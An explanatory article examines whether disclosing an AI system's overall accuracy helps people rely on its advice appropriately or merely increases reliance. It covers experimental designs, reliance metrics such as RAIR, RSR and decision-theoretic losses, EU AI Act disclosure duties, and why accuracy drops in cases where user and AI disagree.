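# Does disclosing an AI system's accuracy improve appropriate reliance or only increase reliance?

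## What is an accuracy disclosure, and what is it supposed to do?

An accuracy disclosure is a statement to users of how often an AI system is right. It is usually a single percentage measured on past cases, such as "correct in 87% of cases". Disclosures matter most where an AI system gives advice and a person makes the final decision. For example, software may recommend whether to grant a loan, and a loan officer then decides. The officer often has no quick way to check the advice, so the developer's accuracy figure is one of the few clues to how much weight the advice deserves.

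Researchers who study how people use computers have run experiments on disclosed accuracy figures since at least 2019. They mostly measure reliance, which means acting on the AI's advice, whether or not the advice is right. Trust, by contrast, is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, distinguish the two because they can differ. A person may think highly of a system that merely agrees with them, or may have to use one they distrust.

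### The advice-taking experiment

Most of the experiments follow a pattern that psychologists call the judge-advisor system, with the human as judge and the AI as advisor. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, used it for loan decisions with 281 people from an online recruitment site. Each participant worked through ten loan applications, and each application went like this:

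1. The participant reads twelve facts about the applicant, such as income, credit history and the size of the loan, and decides whether to grant it.
2. The same application appears again, now with the AI's recommendation.
3. The participant keeps the first answer or changes it. Correct decisions earn a bonus of ten pence each.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. The first group saw only the recommendation. The second also saw the sentence "The accuracy of the system is 75%" beside it. The third saw the percentage together with a comparison to something familiar, such as the five-day weather forecast. Because assignment was random, the researchers could attribute a clear difference in behaviour between the groups to the disclosure.

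An earlier experiment isolated the effect of the accuracy figure even more strictly. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict, for forty real speed dates, whether one person would want to see the other again. Some participants received no accuracy figure. The others were told that the model was right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time, and saw a reminder with every prediction. The model gave everyone the same predictions, so the advice could not explain any difference between the groups.

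Both studies used small prediction models that choose between two answers. These models are very different from the chatbots now in wide use, but researchers still use the same study design. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI's historical accuracy was about 76%. They gave an answer before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and again after seeing an explanation.

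Researchers need the participant's first answer to tell whether someone who ends up agreeing with the AI took its advice or already held the same opinion. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step procedure in 20 of their 22 studies, while four showed the advice from the start (some studies did both). However, many people outside the laboratory see the advice together with the case, and committing to an answer first may make participants more attached to that answer than an ordinary user would be.

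### Four things that can happen to a piece of advice

Suppose someone who would repay a loan applies for one, so the right decision is to grant it. An AI recommends granting or refusing the loan, and the loan officer follows or rejects the recommendation.

| | Officer follows the advice | Officer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** (recommends granting) | Loan granted: appropriate reliance | Loan refused to a good applicant: underreliance |
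| **AI is wrong** (recommends refusing) | Loan refused to a good applicant: overreliance | Loan granted: appropriate reliance |

Reliance means following the AI's advice, whether right or wrong, and covers every case in the "follows" column. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. In this example, both mistakes leave the same good applicant without a loan, although the officer relied on the AI too much in one case and too little in the other. An officer who follows every recommendation never underrelies but overrelies whenever the AI is wrong.

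The officer cannot tell which row of the table applies, because whether an applicant repays becomes clear only months or years later, if at all. Researchers can fill in the table only because they use old cases with known answers. For this reason, He and colleagues qualify their definition by saying that users should rely on the system where it is more accurate than they are. They also note that this is hard to do, since people struggle to judge both their own accuracy on a difficult task and the system's accuracy on a single case.

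The table also leaves out what the officer thought before seeing the AI's recommendation. If the officer had already decided to grant the loan and the AI recommends the same, the final decision matches the advice, but the advice didn't change it. Researchers disagree about whether to count that as reliance.

### Where the figure comes from

To measure accuracy, a developer collects past cases whose outcomes are known and splits them. One part serves to build the model. The developer keeps the rest back, runs the finished model on these "held-out" cases and counts the correct answers:

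accuracy = correct answers ÷ held-out cases

A model that answers 435 of 500 cases correctly has an accuracy of 87%. The cases have to be new to the model because it may have picked up peculiarities of the ones it was trained on, which would make its score on those too high. Yin and colleagues built four models, tested each on 500 speed daters held out from training, and got accuracies of 60%, 70%, 90% and 95%, so every figure they showed participants was the measured accuracy of a real model.

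A figure like this is an estimate. With 500 test cases, chance alone leaves a margin of error of about three percentage points on either side of 87%. A larger problem is that the data developers use to train and test a model may look very different from the cases it is used on, as Yin and colleagues warn. A lender that tested its model on applicants from a period of low interest rates has learned little about how the model will do when rates are high.

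In these experiments, too, the stated accuracy could differ from the model's accuracy on the cases participants saw. In the speed-dating study, the model was right on 80% of the dates shown, whichever figure participants had read. In the loan study, the researchers set the stated accuracy at 75%, a level at which the advice would be useful but following it blindly would carry some risk. They chose a mix of ten easy and hard applications, and the AI was right on six of them, so a participant who expected 75% accuracy on this task would have overestimated the AI.

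### Where users meet it, and what the law requires

Outside experiments, accuracy figures appear mainly in instructions for use, product labels and "model cards", which are short standard descriptions of AI models. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a non-binding draft from January 2025, includes an example model card for medical devices. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the agency wants labels to cover performance data, performance metrics and all known limitations, at a reading level that suits the user.

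US policy on other health software has moved the opposite way. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes a requirement that developers of certified health software supply model-card information, including a tool's intended use, known risks and external validation process. ASTP/ONC, the federal office in charge, proposed scrapping the requirement in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. One of its reasons, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, was a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, so at least one regulator has publicly doubted that this kind of documentation helps its intended users.

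In the European Union the AI Act makes an accuracy declaration compulsory for "high-risk" systems. The duty falls on the provider, the company that supplies the system. The provider must give instructions for use to the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system (in the loan example, the bank). Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, those instructions must include:

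- the level of accuracy, with its metrics, for which the provider has tested and validated the system and which the deployer can expect
- any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that level
- when appropriate, the system's performance for the specific people or groups on whom the deployer will use it.

Article 15 repeats that the instructions must declare the levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics. It sets no minimum percentage. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires only an "appropriate" level throughout the system's life. A non-binding guide by Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), cites two other relevant passages in the Act. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its aims, urges providers to communicate expected performance clearly and without misleading statements. An annex requires the provider's technical documentation to give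 the expected accuracy overall and for specific groups.

As of December 2026, none of these duties applies. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them a few days earlier. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products already covered by EU safety law (Annex I), such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates.

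The rules do not apply to systems on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank could therefore keep using an older loan system for years without receiving a declared accuracy figure.

Participants in the experiments see the percentage on the screen, next to the advice, whereas Articles 13 and 15 only require that it reach the bank, not that anyone show it to the loan officer. The stated purpose of the information in Article 13 is to enable deployers to interpret the output and "use it appropriately". Whether it does so depends on how people respond to it, and researchers have held two quite different expectations about that.

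### Calibration or endorsement

On the more hopeful view, a stated accuracy figure lets people match their reliance to the system's actual quality, which researchers call calibration. Yin and colleagues note that users otherwise have only a limited number of observed predictions and their own knowledge of the field to judge by. The figure gives them more information, so they should rely more on a system with high stated accuracy and less on one with low stated accuracy.

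An accuracy disclosure could even help with single cases. Suppose a loan officer knows that the AI is right 75% of the time. When the two disagree, a sensible rule would be for the officer to keep their own answer if they are more than 75% sure of it, and otherwise switch to the AI's. The AI's percentage is the same for every application, but the officer's certainty varies, so the rule can favor the officer in one case and the AI in another. The rule works only if the officer's certainty is realistic.

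Calibration can also mean something less demanding. By one of several measures listed in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), reliance is excessive when users accept advice more often than the system is right. An officer who accepts 75 out of 100 recommendations from a 75%-accurate system passes that test, even if the officer picks the 75 at random. But random picking would mean accepting about 56 right and 19 wrong recommendations, and rejecting about 19 right and 6 wrong ones. The officer would decide about 62 applications correctly, compared with 75 by following the AI every time. Matching the overall rate helps little unless the user also picks the right cases. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) makes a related distinction between deciding whether to trust a system as a whole, as with a self-driving car, and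 judging each case separately, as with decision support. An overall percentage seems better suited to the first kind of choice, such as a bank's decision about whether to buy a loan system.

The sceptical view is that users read the figure as an endorsement. "87% accurate" sounds like a good mark, which makes people more willing to follow the system's recommendations, including its mistakes. Raees and Papangelis note that users of a highly accurate system may get better results by accepting all its suggestions, but they are merely complying. Before testing the effect of source links in chatbot answers, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, suggested that people might click the links and check the answer, or might take them as a sign of credibility and defer without checking. The second response seems likelier for an accuracy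 figure because, unlike a link, it gives users nothing to open and check.

An accuracy figure that works as an endorsement need not make people's decisions worse overall. When He and colleagues gave their ten loan applications to 20 people without any AI advice, those people decided 43% of them correctly. The AI was right on 60%, so someone who followed it blindly would have done better than the average person working alone, while accepting all four of its mistakes. A higher score therefore cannot show which view is correct, because both allow for people to follow more of the right advice once they know that a system is good. The views differ on wrong advice, which people should reject more often if the figure helps them to judge, and accept more often if it works as an endorsement.

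## How can a study tell better reliance from more reliance?

To see which expectation is right, researchers have to count right and wrong advice separately, and several common measures add the two together. Suppose an AI and a user work through 100 cases with two possible answers each. The AI is right on 80, the user's first answer is right on 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average the cases then divide like this:

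- both are right on 56
- only the AI is right on 24
- only the user is right on 14
- both are wrong on 6.

They disagree on 38 cases (24 + 14), and in each of those exactly one of them is right. The three simplest measures are:

agreement rate = final decisions that match the AI's advice ÷ all decisions

switch rate = first answers given up for the AI's ÷ cases of initial disagreement

accuracy after initial disagreement = correct final decisions in those cases ÷ cases of initial disagreement

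Raees and Papangelis define all three this way in their review, but some studies divide the number of switches by all cases instead. In this example, someone who switches 19 times has a switch rate of 50% by the first method and 19% by the second.

Three hypothetical users give the same first answers. Ana switches in half of the disagreements, chosen at random. Ben also switches in half, but he chooses better when to switch. Carla switches in all of them.

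| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice (of 24) | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| Switches to wrong advice (of 14) | 7 | 3 | 14 |
| Agreement rate | 81% | 81% | 100% |
| Switch rate (disagreements only) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 50% | 71% | 63% |
| Final accuracy | 75% | 83% | 80% |

Ana and Ben have identical agreement and switch rates, although only Ben can tell good advice from bad. The agreement rate also includes agreement that the advice didn't cause. It would be 62% for a user who never looked at the advice, because the user's own answers already match the AI's in 62 cases, and it would rise if users simply got better at the task.

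Accuracy after initial disagreement distinguishes Ana from Ben. But Carla, who makes no attempt to judge the advice, scores higher than Ana because the AI is right in 24 of the 38 disagreements.

### Counting the two kinds of success separately

The measure that many researchers now use comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. It consists of two shares:

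relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers changed to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Ana has a RAIR of 50% (12 of 24) and an RSR of 50% (7 of 14). Ben has 67% and 79%, and Carla has 100% and 0%.

RAIR and RSR both leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the AI's advice, because researchers cannot tell from those cases whether the person relied on the AI. Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical difference between an AI that talks someone out of a right answer and one that repeats a mistake the person would have made anyway. As a result, neither measure covers what happens when the AI confirms a user's mistake.

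The two shares have to be read together, because a person who never switches has an RSR of 100% but a RAIR of zero, and Carla has the reverse. In a two-option task, the shares add up to about 100% for anyone whose switching is unrelated to whether the advice is right, as they do for Ana and Carla. Ben's add up to 145%. The amount above 100% is a simple measure of discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong.

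This check changes how to interpret Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. In it, 199 people each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The AI was 86% accurate in testing, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them. They gave participants no accuracy figure. One group saw only the advice, and the other also saw which words had influenced it.

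| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Sum | 101.5% | 108.4% |

Participants in the advice-only group seem to have stuck to their first answers whatever the AI recommended. Schemmer and colleagues took the group's high RSR as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but they also kept about 70% of their wrong first answers when the advice was right. The highlighted words raised RAIR, at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), and did not clearly change RSR, so the group that saw them may have discriminated slightly between right and wrong advice.

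RAIR and RSR can also move in opposite directions. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, helped by two AI models in turn. They trained one model on equal numbers of each disease and the other on far too many dengue cases. They again chose the cases so that each model was right on half of them. Participants accepted much more right advice from the balanced model (average RAIR of 0.55, against 0.12 with the dengue-heavy model) but also gave up more of their own right answers to it (average RSR of 0.58, against 0.75). A switch rate would have shown only the increase. The two models were equally accurate on these cases, so disclosing that accuracy could not have shown participants that one model's mistakes followed a pattern.

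Adding RAIR and RSR is less informative when there are three possible answers, because the user and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, and the user can switch to an answer that neither of them gave. Von Felten and colleagues instead compared each share with a chance level of one third. 20 of the 46 participants did better than chance on both shares with the balanced model, and none did with the other model.

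Calculating RAIR and RSR requires each participant's first answer, given before they see the AI's advice. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that participants' attachment to that answer may explain the low RAIR in their experiment. They suggest estimating first answers from people who solved the same cases without AI, though this is also an approximation.

Another problem is that each person's score can rest on very few cases. In the 2023 loan experiment, the AI was wrong on four of the ten applications. If participants got about 43% of their first answers right, as people working without AI did, each person's RSR rested on about two applications. One person's score is therefore weak evidence, though averages over many participants can still be informative.

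### Why following more advice can raise accuracy by itself

Many studies judge a disclosure by whether final decisions improve. In a task with two options, the final accuracy depends on three numbers:

final accuracy = a·x + (1 − a)(1 − y)

Here *a* is the AI's accuracy, *x* is the share of right advice that the user follows, and *y* is the share of wrong advice that the user follows. The first part of the formula covers right advice that the user follows, and the second covers wrong advice that the user rejects. In a two-option task, rejecting wrong advice means choosing the right answer.

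Suppose a user cannot tell right advice from wrong and follows the same share of both. Then *x* and *y* are equal, and the formula becomes:

final accuracy = (1 − a) + (2a − 1)·x

The term (2a − 1) is positive whenever *a* is above one half. So if the AI is right more than half the time, this user's accuracy rises with every extra piece of advice followed, without any improvement in judgment. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the results look like this:

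| Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | All advice followed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 56% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| 70% | 20% | 60% | 72% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

A disclosure that moved users from the first row to the second would raise their accuracy by 12 points. That would look like a success, even though their rates of following right and wrong advice would rise equally. A disclosure that moved them from the first row to the third would raise their accuracy by 16 points without changing how much advice they follow, though they would still be less accurate than someone who followed all of it.

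Real users usually know something about the task, so they follow right advice more often than wrong advice even if they cannot judge the advice. Ana follows 85% of the right advice (68 of 80 cases) and 65% of the wrong advice (13 of 20), even though she tosses a coin to decide whether to switch. The 20-point gap comes from her own first answers, which are more often right than wrong. If she never switched, her final answers would match 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, a gap of 40 points.

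More random switching therefore narrows the gap. Users like Ana already agree with most of the right advice, so their rate of following wrong advice can rise more. Her accuracy still rises, from 70% without switching to 75%, and it would reach 80% if she always switched. For users who form their own answers, random switching improves accuracy whenever the AI is more accurate than they are, so an AI accuracy above 50% is not enough to ensure a gain. In a disclosure experiment, random assignment should make users' own knowledge about equal across groups. Researchers can also compare switches to right and wrong advice only when the user and the AI disagree, as RAIR and RSR do.

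Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use this arithmetic to separate the quantity of reliance (how much advice people follow) from its quality (how well they choose which advice to follow). Researchers can use their method without collecting people's answers before they see the advice.

In one of their hypothetical examples, an AI is right 70% of the time and users follow half of its advice at random, which gives an accuracy of 50%. Two different kinds of explanation each raise the accuracy to 60%:

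- With one kind, users follow only 30% of the advice, and all of it is right.
- With the other, users follow 90% of the advice, including every wrong recommendation, and the few recommendations they reject are all right.

Accuracy alone would make the two explanations look equally good.

To score quality, Schoeffer and colleagues work out the worst and best accuracy a user could reach while following a given amount of advice. Their score, *Q*, shows where the user's actual accuracy falls between the two, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. In the table above, someone who follows 60% of the advice could reach an accuracy of 40% to 80%. An accuracy of 56% gives a *Q* of 0.4, and 72% gives 0.8.

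*Q* is harder to compare between groups that follow different amounts of advice. Someone who follows 80% of the advice at random has an accuracy of 68% and a *Q* of only 0.2, although they are no worse at telling correct advice from incorrect advice than someone who follows 60% at random. A fair comparison needs the *Q* that random following would give at each rate.

The underlying counts are easier to interpret. Schoeffer and colleagues split the results of two earlier experiments on explanations by whether the advice was right or wrong. Their figures imply that participants in one condition of a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues followed 85% of the right advice and 87% of the wrong advice. In the baseline condition of Schoeffer and colleagues' own 2024 experiment, participants followed 67% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. The 2024 participants were better at choosing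 which advice to follow, though some of that difference may come from what they knew about the task.

Luck also matters when there are few cases. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right on six of ten cases, as in the loan experiment, a person who follows nine of its ten recommendations, chosen at random, has a 40% chance of beating it. Complementarity, in which human and AI together do better than either alone, can therefore appear in one person's results by chance.

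### Ability and willingness

Signal detection theory is another way to separate how well people judge from how readily they act. It describes how someone decides whether an uncertain observation contains a signal, such as a machine fault, or only noise. Sensitivity (d′) is the ability to tell the two apart, and the threshold is how much evidence a person needs before treating an observation as a signal. A person who lowers their threshold catches more signals but also raises more false alarms, while their sensitivity stays the same.

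Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, used the theory to find out why people make poor use of a machine's help. Sixty students played factory quality inspectors. They judged whether items were defective from a rectangle's length, while a red or green light showed an automatic system's classification. The researchers set the students' and the system's sensitivity at either 1.0 or 2.3 by changing how much the possible readings for good and defective items overlapped.

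When students with a sensitivity of 1.0 worked with a system at 2.3, their combined sensitivity was 2.0. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangle and following the light. They fell short because they gave the system too little weight. An ideal inspector would have moved the cut-off for rejecting an item by 3.9 units depending on the colour of the light, but these students moved it by only 2.0.

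In that experiment the signal was a defective item. Researchers can also treat right advice as the signal, as Schoeffer and colleagues note that some have done with AI errors. Following right advice is then a hit and following wrong advice a false alarm. Under the theory's standard assumptions:

d′ = z(x) − z(y)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Anyone who follows the same share of right and wrong advice has a d′ of zero, whether that share is 60% or 80%. Following 70% of right advice and 20% of wrong gives a d′ of about 1.4.

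The best threshold for that user depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right 80% of the time and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the user should reject its advice only when the evidence they see is at least four times as likely to occur with wrong advice as with right advice. With the same d′ of about 1.4, the user would then follow about 96% of right advice and 63% of wrong advice. The user's accuracy would rise from 72% to 84%, although they would follow three times as much wrong advice as before.

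Disclosing an AI's overall accuracy can help users set a sensible threshold for accepting its advice. If the AI is good, they may then accept more of both its right and its wrong advice. An increase in accepted wrong advice therefore doesn't by itself show that the disclosure did harm. Researchers have to weigh that overreliance against the additional right advice users accepted.

### Two sources of loss

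Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure both problems by how much each lowers the score. They define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They compare real users with an ideal user who sees the same information and always makes the best choice between the two answers.

Suppose an AI and a user disagree on 100 cases with two options, and each right answer earns a point. Sixty cases are routine, and the AI is right on 54 of them. Forty are unusual, and the AI is right on only 16. The framework uses four scores:

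- **The baseline** is the better of always following the AI (70 points) and never following it (30 points), so it is 70.
- **The benchmark** is the ideal user's score. Following the AI on routine cases and rejecting it on unusual ones earns 54 + 24 = 78 points.
- **The actual score** is what a real user earns. Someone who follows the AI on 80 cases chosen at random gets about 62 points.
- **The best score at the same reliance** is what an ideal user would earn if they also had to follow the AI 80 times. They would choose all the routine cases and 20 unusual ones, and earn 74 points.

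The real user falls 16 points short of the benchmark. Four of those points (78 − 74) are reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often. The other 12 (74 − 62) are discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, here eight points, to put different studies on a common scale.

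The two losses do not always need separate remedies. By this definition the user overrelies, because the ideal user would follow the AI in only 60 cases. But a user who cannot tell routine cases from unusual ones would do better by following it in all 100, which would earn 70 points. Guo and colleagues expect that attempts to reduce one loss will usually affect the other.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments, one of which included an accuracy disclosure. In that experiment, Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with different kinds of AI help. Participants who saw the AI's verdict with its accuracy did best, and they also accepted its advice most often. In their reanalysis, Guo and colleagues found that these participants had a similar reliance loss to those who saw the verdict with highlighted words, but a smaller discrimination loss.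 They conclude that the accuracy figure helped people see when the AI was more likely to be right than they were.

That is limited evidence for the hopeful view. The comparison was with highlighted words, so it does not show what the accuracy figure added beyond the verdict alone. Guo and colleagues also found the experiment poorly suited to testing whether people can improve on an AI, because the AI was so much better than the participants that always following it would have beaten every group.

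Guo and colleagues' second reanalysis was of a study by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed it more often than the ideal user would, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and Guo and colleagues doubt that making people more aware of the AI's overall accuracy would solve that problem.

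In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some answered before seeing the AI's prediction, while others saw it from the start. Reliance loss was lower among those who answered first, but discrimination loss was slightly higher. This suggests that the usual two-step procedure can change the behaviour researchers are trying to measure.

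### Mistakes that nobody could have spotted

RAIR, RSR and the shares of right and wrong advice followed all measure the quality of reliance by outcomes. Suppose an AI recommends a loan for an applicant with a secure job and a spotless record, the officer agrees, and the applicant then falls ill and cannot repay. A researcher using past cases would count this as overreliance, even though the officer made no mistake given the information available.

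Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that a person might notice, from random errors, which have none. If all of an AI's errors were random, the user's best policy would be to always follow the AI if it is more accurate than they are, and never follow it if it is less accurate. A user who always followed a more accurate AI would then have an RSR of zero, despite using the best policy. Schemmer and colleagues therefore describe perfect scores on both measures as a theoretical goal that people will probably not reach.

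Fok and Weld (2023), whose argument Guo and colleagues take up, propose judging reliance by the user's strategy instead of the outcome. Following the AI is then appropriate if, given what was known at the time, the AI was more likely to be right than the user. This also separates close calls from serious misjudgments. Choosing the AI when it had a 51% chance of being right and the user had a 49% chance is almost harmless, but if the AI turns out to be wrong, a count of outcomes includes that choice as a mistake like any other.

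To grade the strategy, researchers have to estimate how likely the AI and the user were to be right on each kind of case. If every case is different, as with written reviews, they cannot look up how often the AI was right on identical ones. Guo and colleagues calculated two versions of their benchmark. One treats the observed results as if the ideal user could have foreseen them, which makes the benchmark too high. The other groups similar cases together, which makes it too low. They report that their conclusions held with both.

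The objection is strongest when researchers use outcomes to judge a single decision or to set an absolute standard. It is weaker when they compare randomly assigned groups on the same cases, because errors that nobody could have spotted are then equally common in both groups. If people who saw an accuracy figure reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice, undetectable errors cannot explain the difference.

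### What studies now report

Raees and Papangelis searched for studies published up to 2025 that measured appropriate reliance through people's actual decisions. Among the 22 they found, the most common measures were:

| Measure | Studies reporting it |
|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 16 |
| Overreliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Agreement rate | 8 |
| Switch rate | 8 |
| Underreliance | 8 |
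| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 |

These numbers probably make the field look better than it is, because the reviewers excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching. Such studies can show that a disclosure made people rely on an AI more, but not whether people got better at choosing which advice to follow.

The reviewers also found that researchers define appropriate reliance differently. Ten studies used what the reviewers call the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final decision. Ten followed Schemmer and colleagues and counted only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. The other two used a "dominance" view, based on whether the AI's influence on people helps or harms their decisions.

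The same behavior can therefore produce quite different figures for overreliance. Ana ends up following 13 of the AI's 20 wrong recommendations, so on the traditional view her overreliance is 65%. But in six of those cases she had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. If we count only the 14 cases where she started with the right answer, she switches to the wrong one in seven, and her overreliance is 50%. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides those seven by all 38 disagreements, which gives 18%. We can compare how a disclosure changed overreliance in two experiments only if both calculate overreliance the same way.

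## Why does an overall accuracy figure say so little about the case at hand?

Users need some sign of which recommendations are wrong to reject more wrong advice without also rejecting more right advice. An overall accuracy figure does not provide one. For example, a loan officer would see the same "75% accurate" label beside both right and wrong recommendations.

### A signal that never changes

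The argument runs as follows:

1. An overall accuracy figure is the same for every case, whether the AI's advice is right or wrong.
2. It therefore gives users no reason to doubt one piece of advice more than another.
3. Users who know nothing else about the individual cases can decide only how much advice to follow, not which advice.
4. Such users do best by always following the AI if it is more accurate than they are, and by never following it if it is less accurate.
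5. At best, then, they match the AI's accuracy or their own, whichever is higher.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who get the same kind of output every time have no basis for following the advice in one case and overriding it in the next. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) likewise regards overall accuracy as broad guidance that doesn't inform users about individual predictions. Earlier, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) distinguished raising people's trust in an AI from helping them see when that trust is warranted.

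The fourth step is arithmetic. Suppose a user adopts the AI's answer in a share *p* of cases, chosen at random, and gives their own answer in the rest:

final accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·h

Here *a* is the AI's accuracy and *h* is the user's. The result is a weighted average of the two, so it can't exceed the higher one. That is why Ana, who switched at random in the earlier example, ended up between her own 70% and the AI's 80%.

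Deciding case by case whether to accept a decision aid's advice can produce worse results than always accepting it or always ignoring it. In *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, a paper from the late 1980s, Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013) imagine an aid that is right 70% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time alone. The user considers each recommendation and accepts half of them. Considering the advice leaves less time to work on the other half, so the user gets only 40% of those right. The final accuracy is 55%, worse than either the aid or the user alone. They conclude that users who cannot tell when the aid is likely to be wrong should routinely accept its advice or routinely ignore it.

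Lehner and colleagues reject the objection that people are more likely to accept good advice than bad, because this would require the less accurate problem solver to outperform the more accurate one before starting on the problem. Their argument is weaker when the user has information that the AI lacks. In an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) uses "broken leg" for cases in which human judgment correctly identifies an algorithm's error. A loan officer might know, for instance, that the applicant's employer announced its closure that morning, but the officer would have known this without the accuracy figure.

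People also often fail to follow an "always or never" rule. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) describes experiments in which people predict whether a red or a green light will come on next, knowing the probability of each. If red comes on 70% of the time, always predicting red is right 70% of the time. Many people instead predict red in about 70% of the rounds, which psychologists call probability matching, and they are right only 58% of the time. A loan officer who accepts a random 75% of the recommendations from a 75%-accurate system makes the same mistake.

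### The AI is less reliable when the user disagrees

Advice can change a decision only if the user would otherwise have decided differently, and the AI's accuracy in those cases can be far from its overall accuracy. In a task with two options, the user and the AI disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, only the AI is right with probability a(1 − h), and only the user is right with probability h(1 − a). So:

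chance that the AI is right in a disagreement = a(1 − h) ÷ [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

In the previous section's example, the AI is right 80% of the time and the user 70%. When they disagree, the AI is right in 24 cases out of 38, or 63%. When they agree, both are right in 56 cases out of 62, or 90%. The 80% figure is an average over these two situations, so it is too high when they disagree and too low when they agree.

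The result depends heavily on the user. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the formula gives:

| User's own accuracy | Chance that the AI is right in a disagreement |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 70% | 63% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 31% |

The disclosed 80% is the AI's accuracy in disagreements only if the user is guessing. If the user is as accurate as the AI, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree, and a user who is more accurate should usually keep their own answer. A novice and an expert should therefore draw different conclusions from the same figure, and both need to know their own accuracy to do so.

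Real data fit the formula fairly well. Campagner and colleagues collected results from seven clinical studies in which medical professionals gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer (simulated in some of the studies) and then gave a final diagnosis. Their counts show how often the AI was right when exactly one of the two was:

| Study | AI's accuracy | Clinicians' accuracy before advice | AI right in disagreements | Formula |
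|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 80% | 76% | 56% | 56% |
| Heart recordings (ECG) | 70% | 59% | 68% | 62% |
| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 79% | 48% | 48% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 83% | 73% | 68% | 65% |
| Endoscopy: inflammatory lesions | 81% | 78% | 57% | 55% |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 80% | 83% | 45% | 46% |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 73% | 77% | 42% | 45% |

In the knee study, a radiologist who knew that the AI was 80% accurate might have expected it to be right in four out of five disagreements. It was right in 284 of 507, or 56%. In three of the seven studies, the AI was wrong in most disagreements, although it was right on at least 73% of all cases.

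In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time overall, but about 62% of the time when it disagreed with the person. It disagreed and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%.
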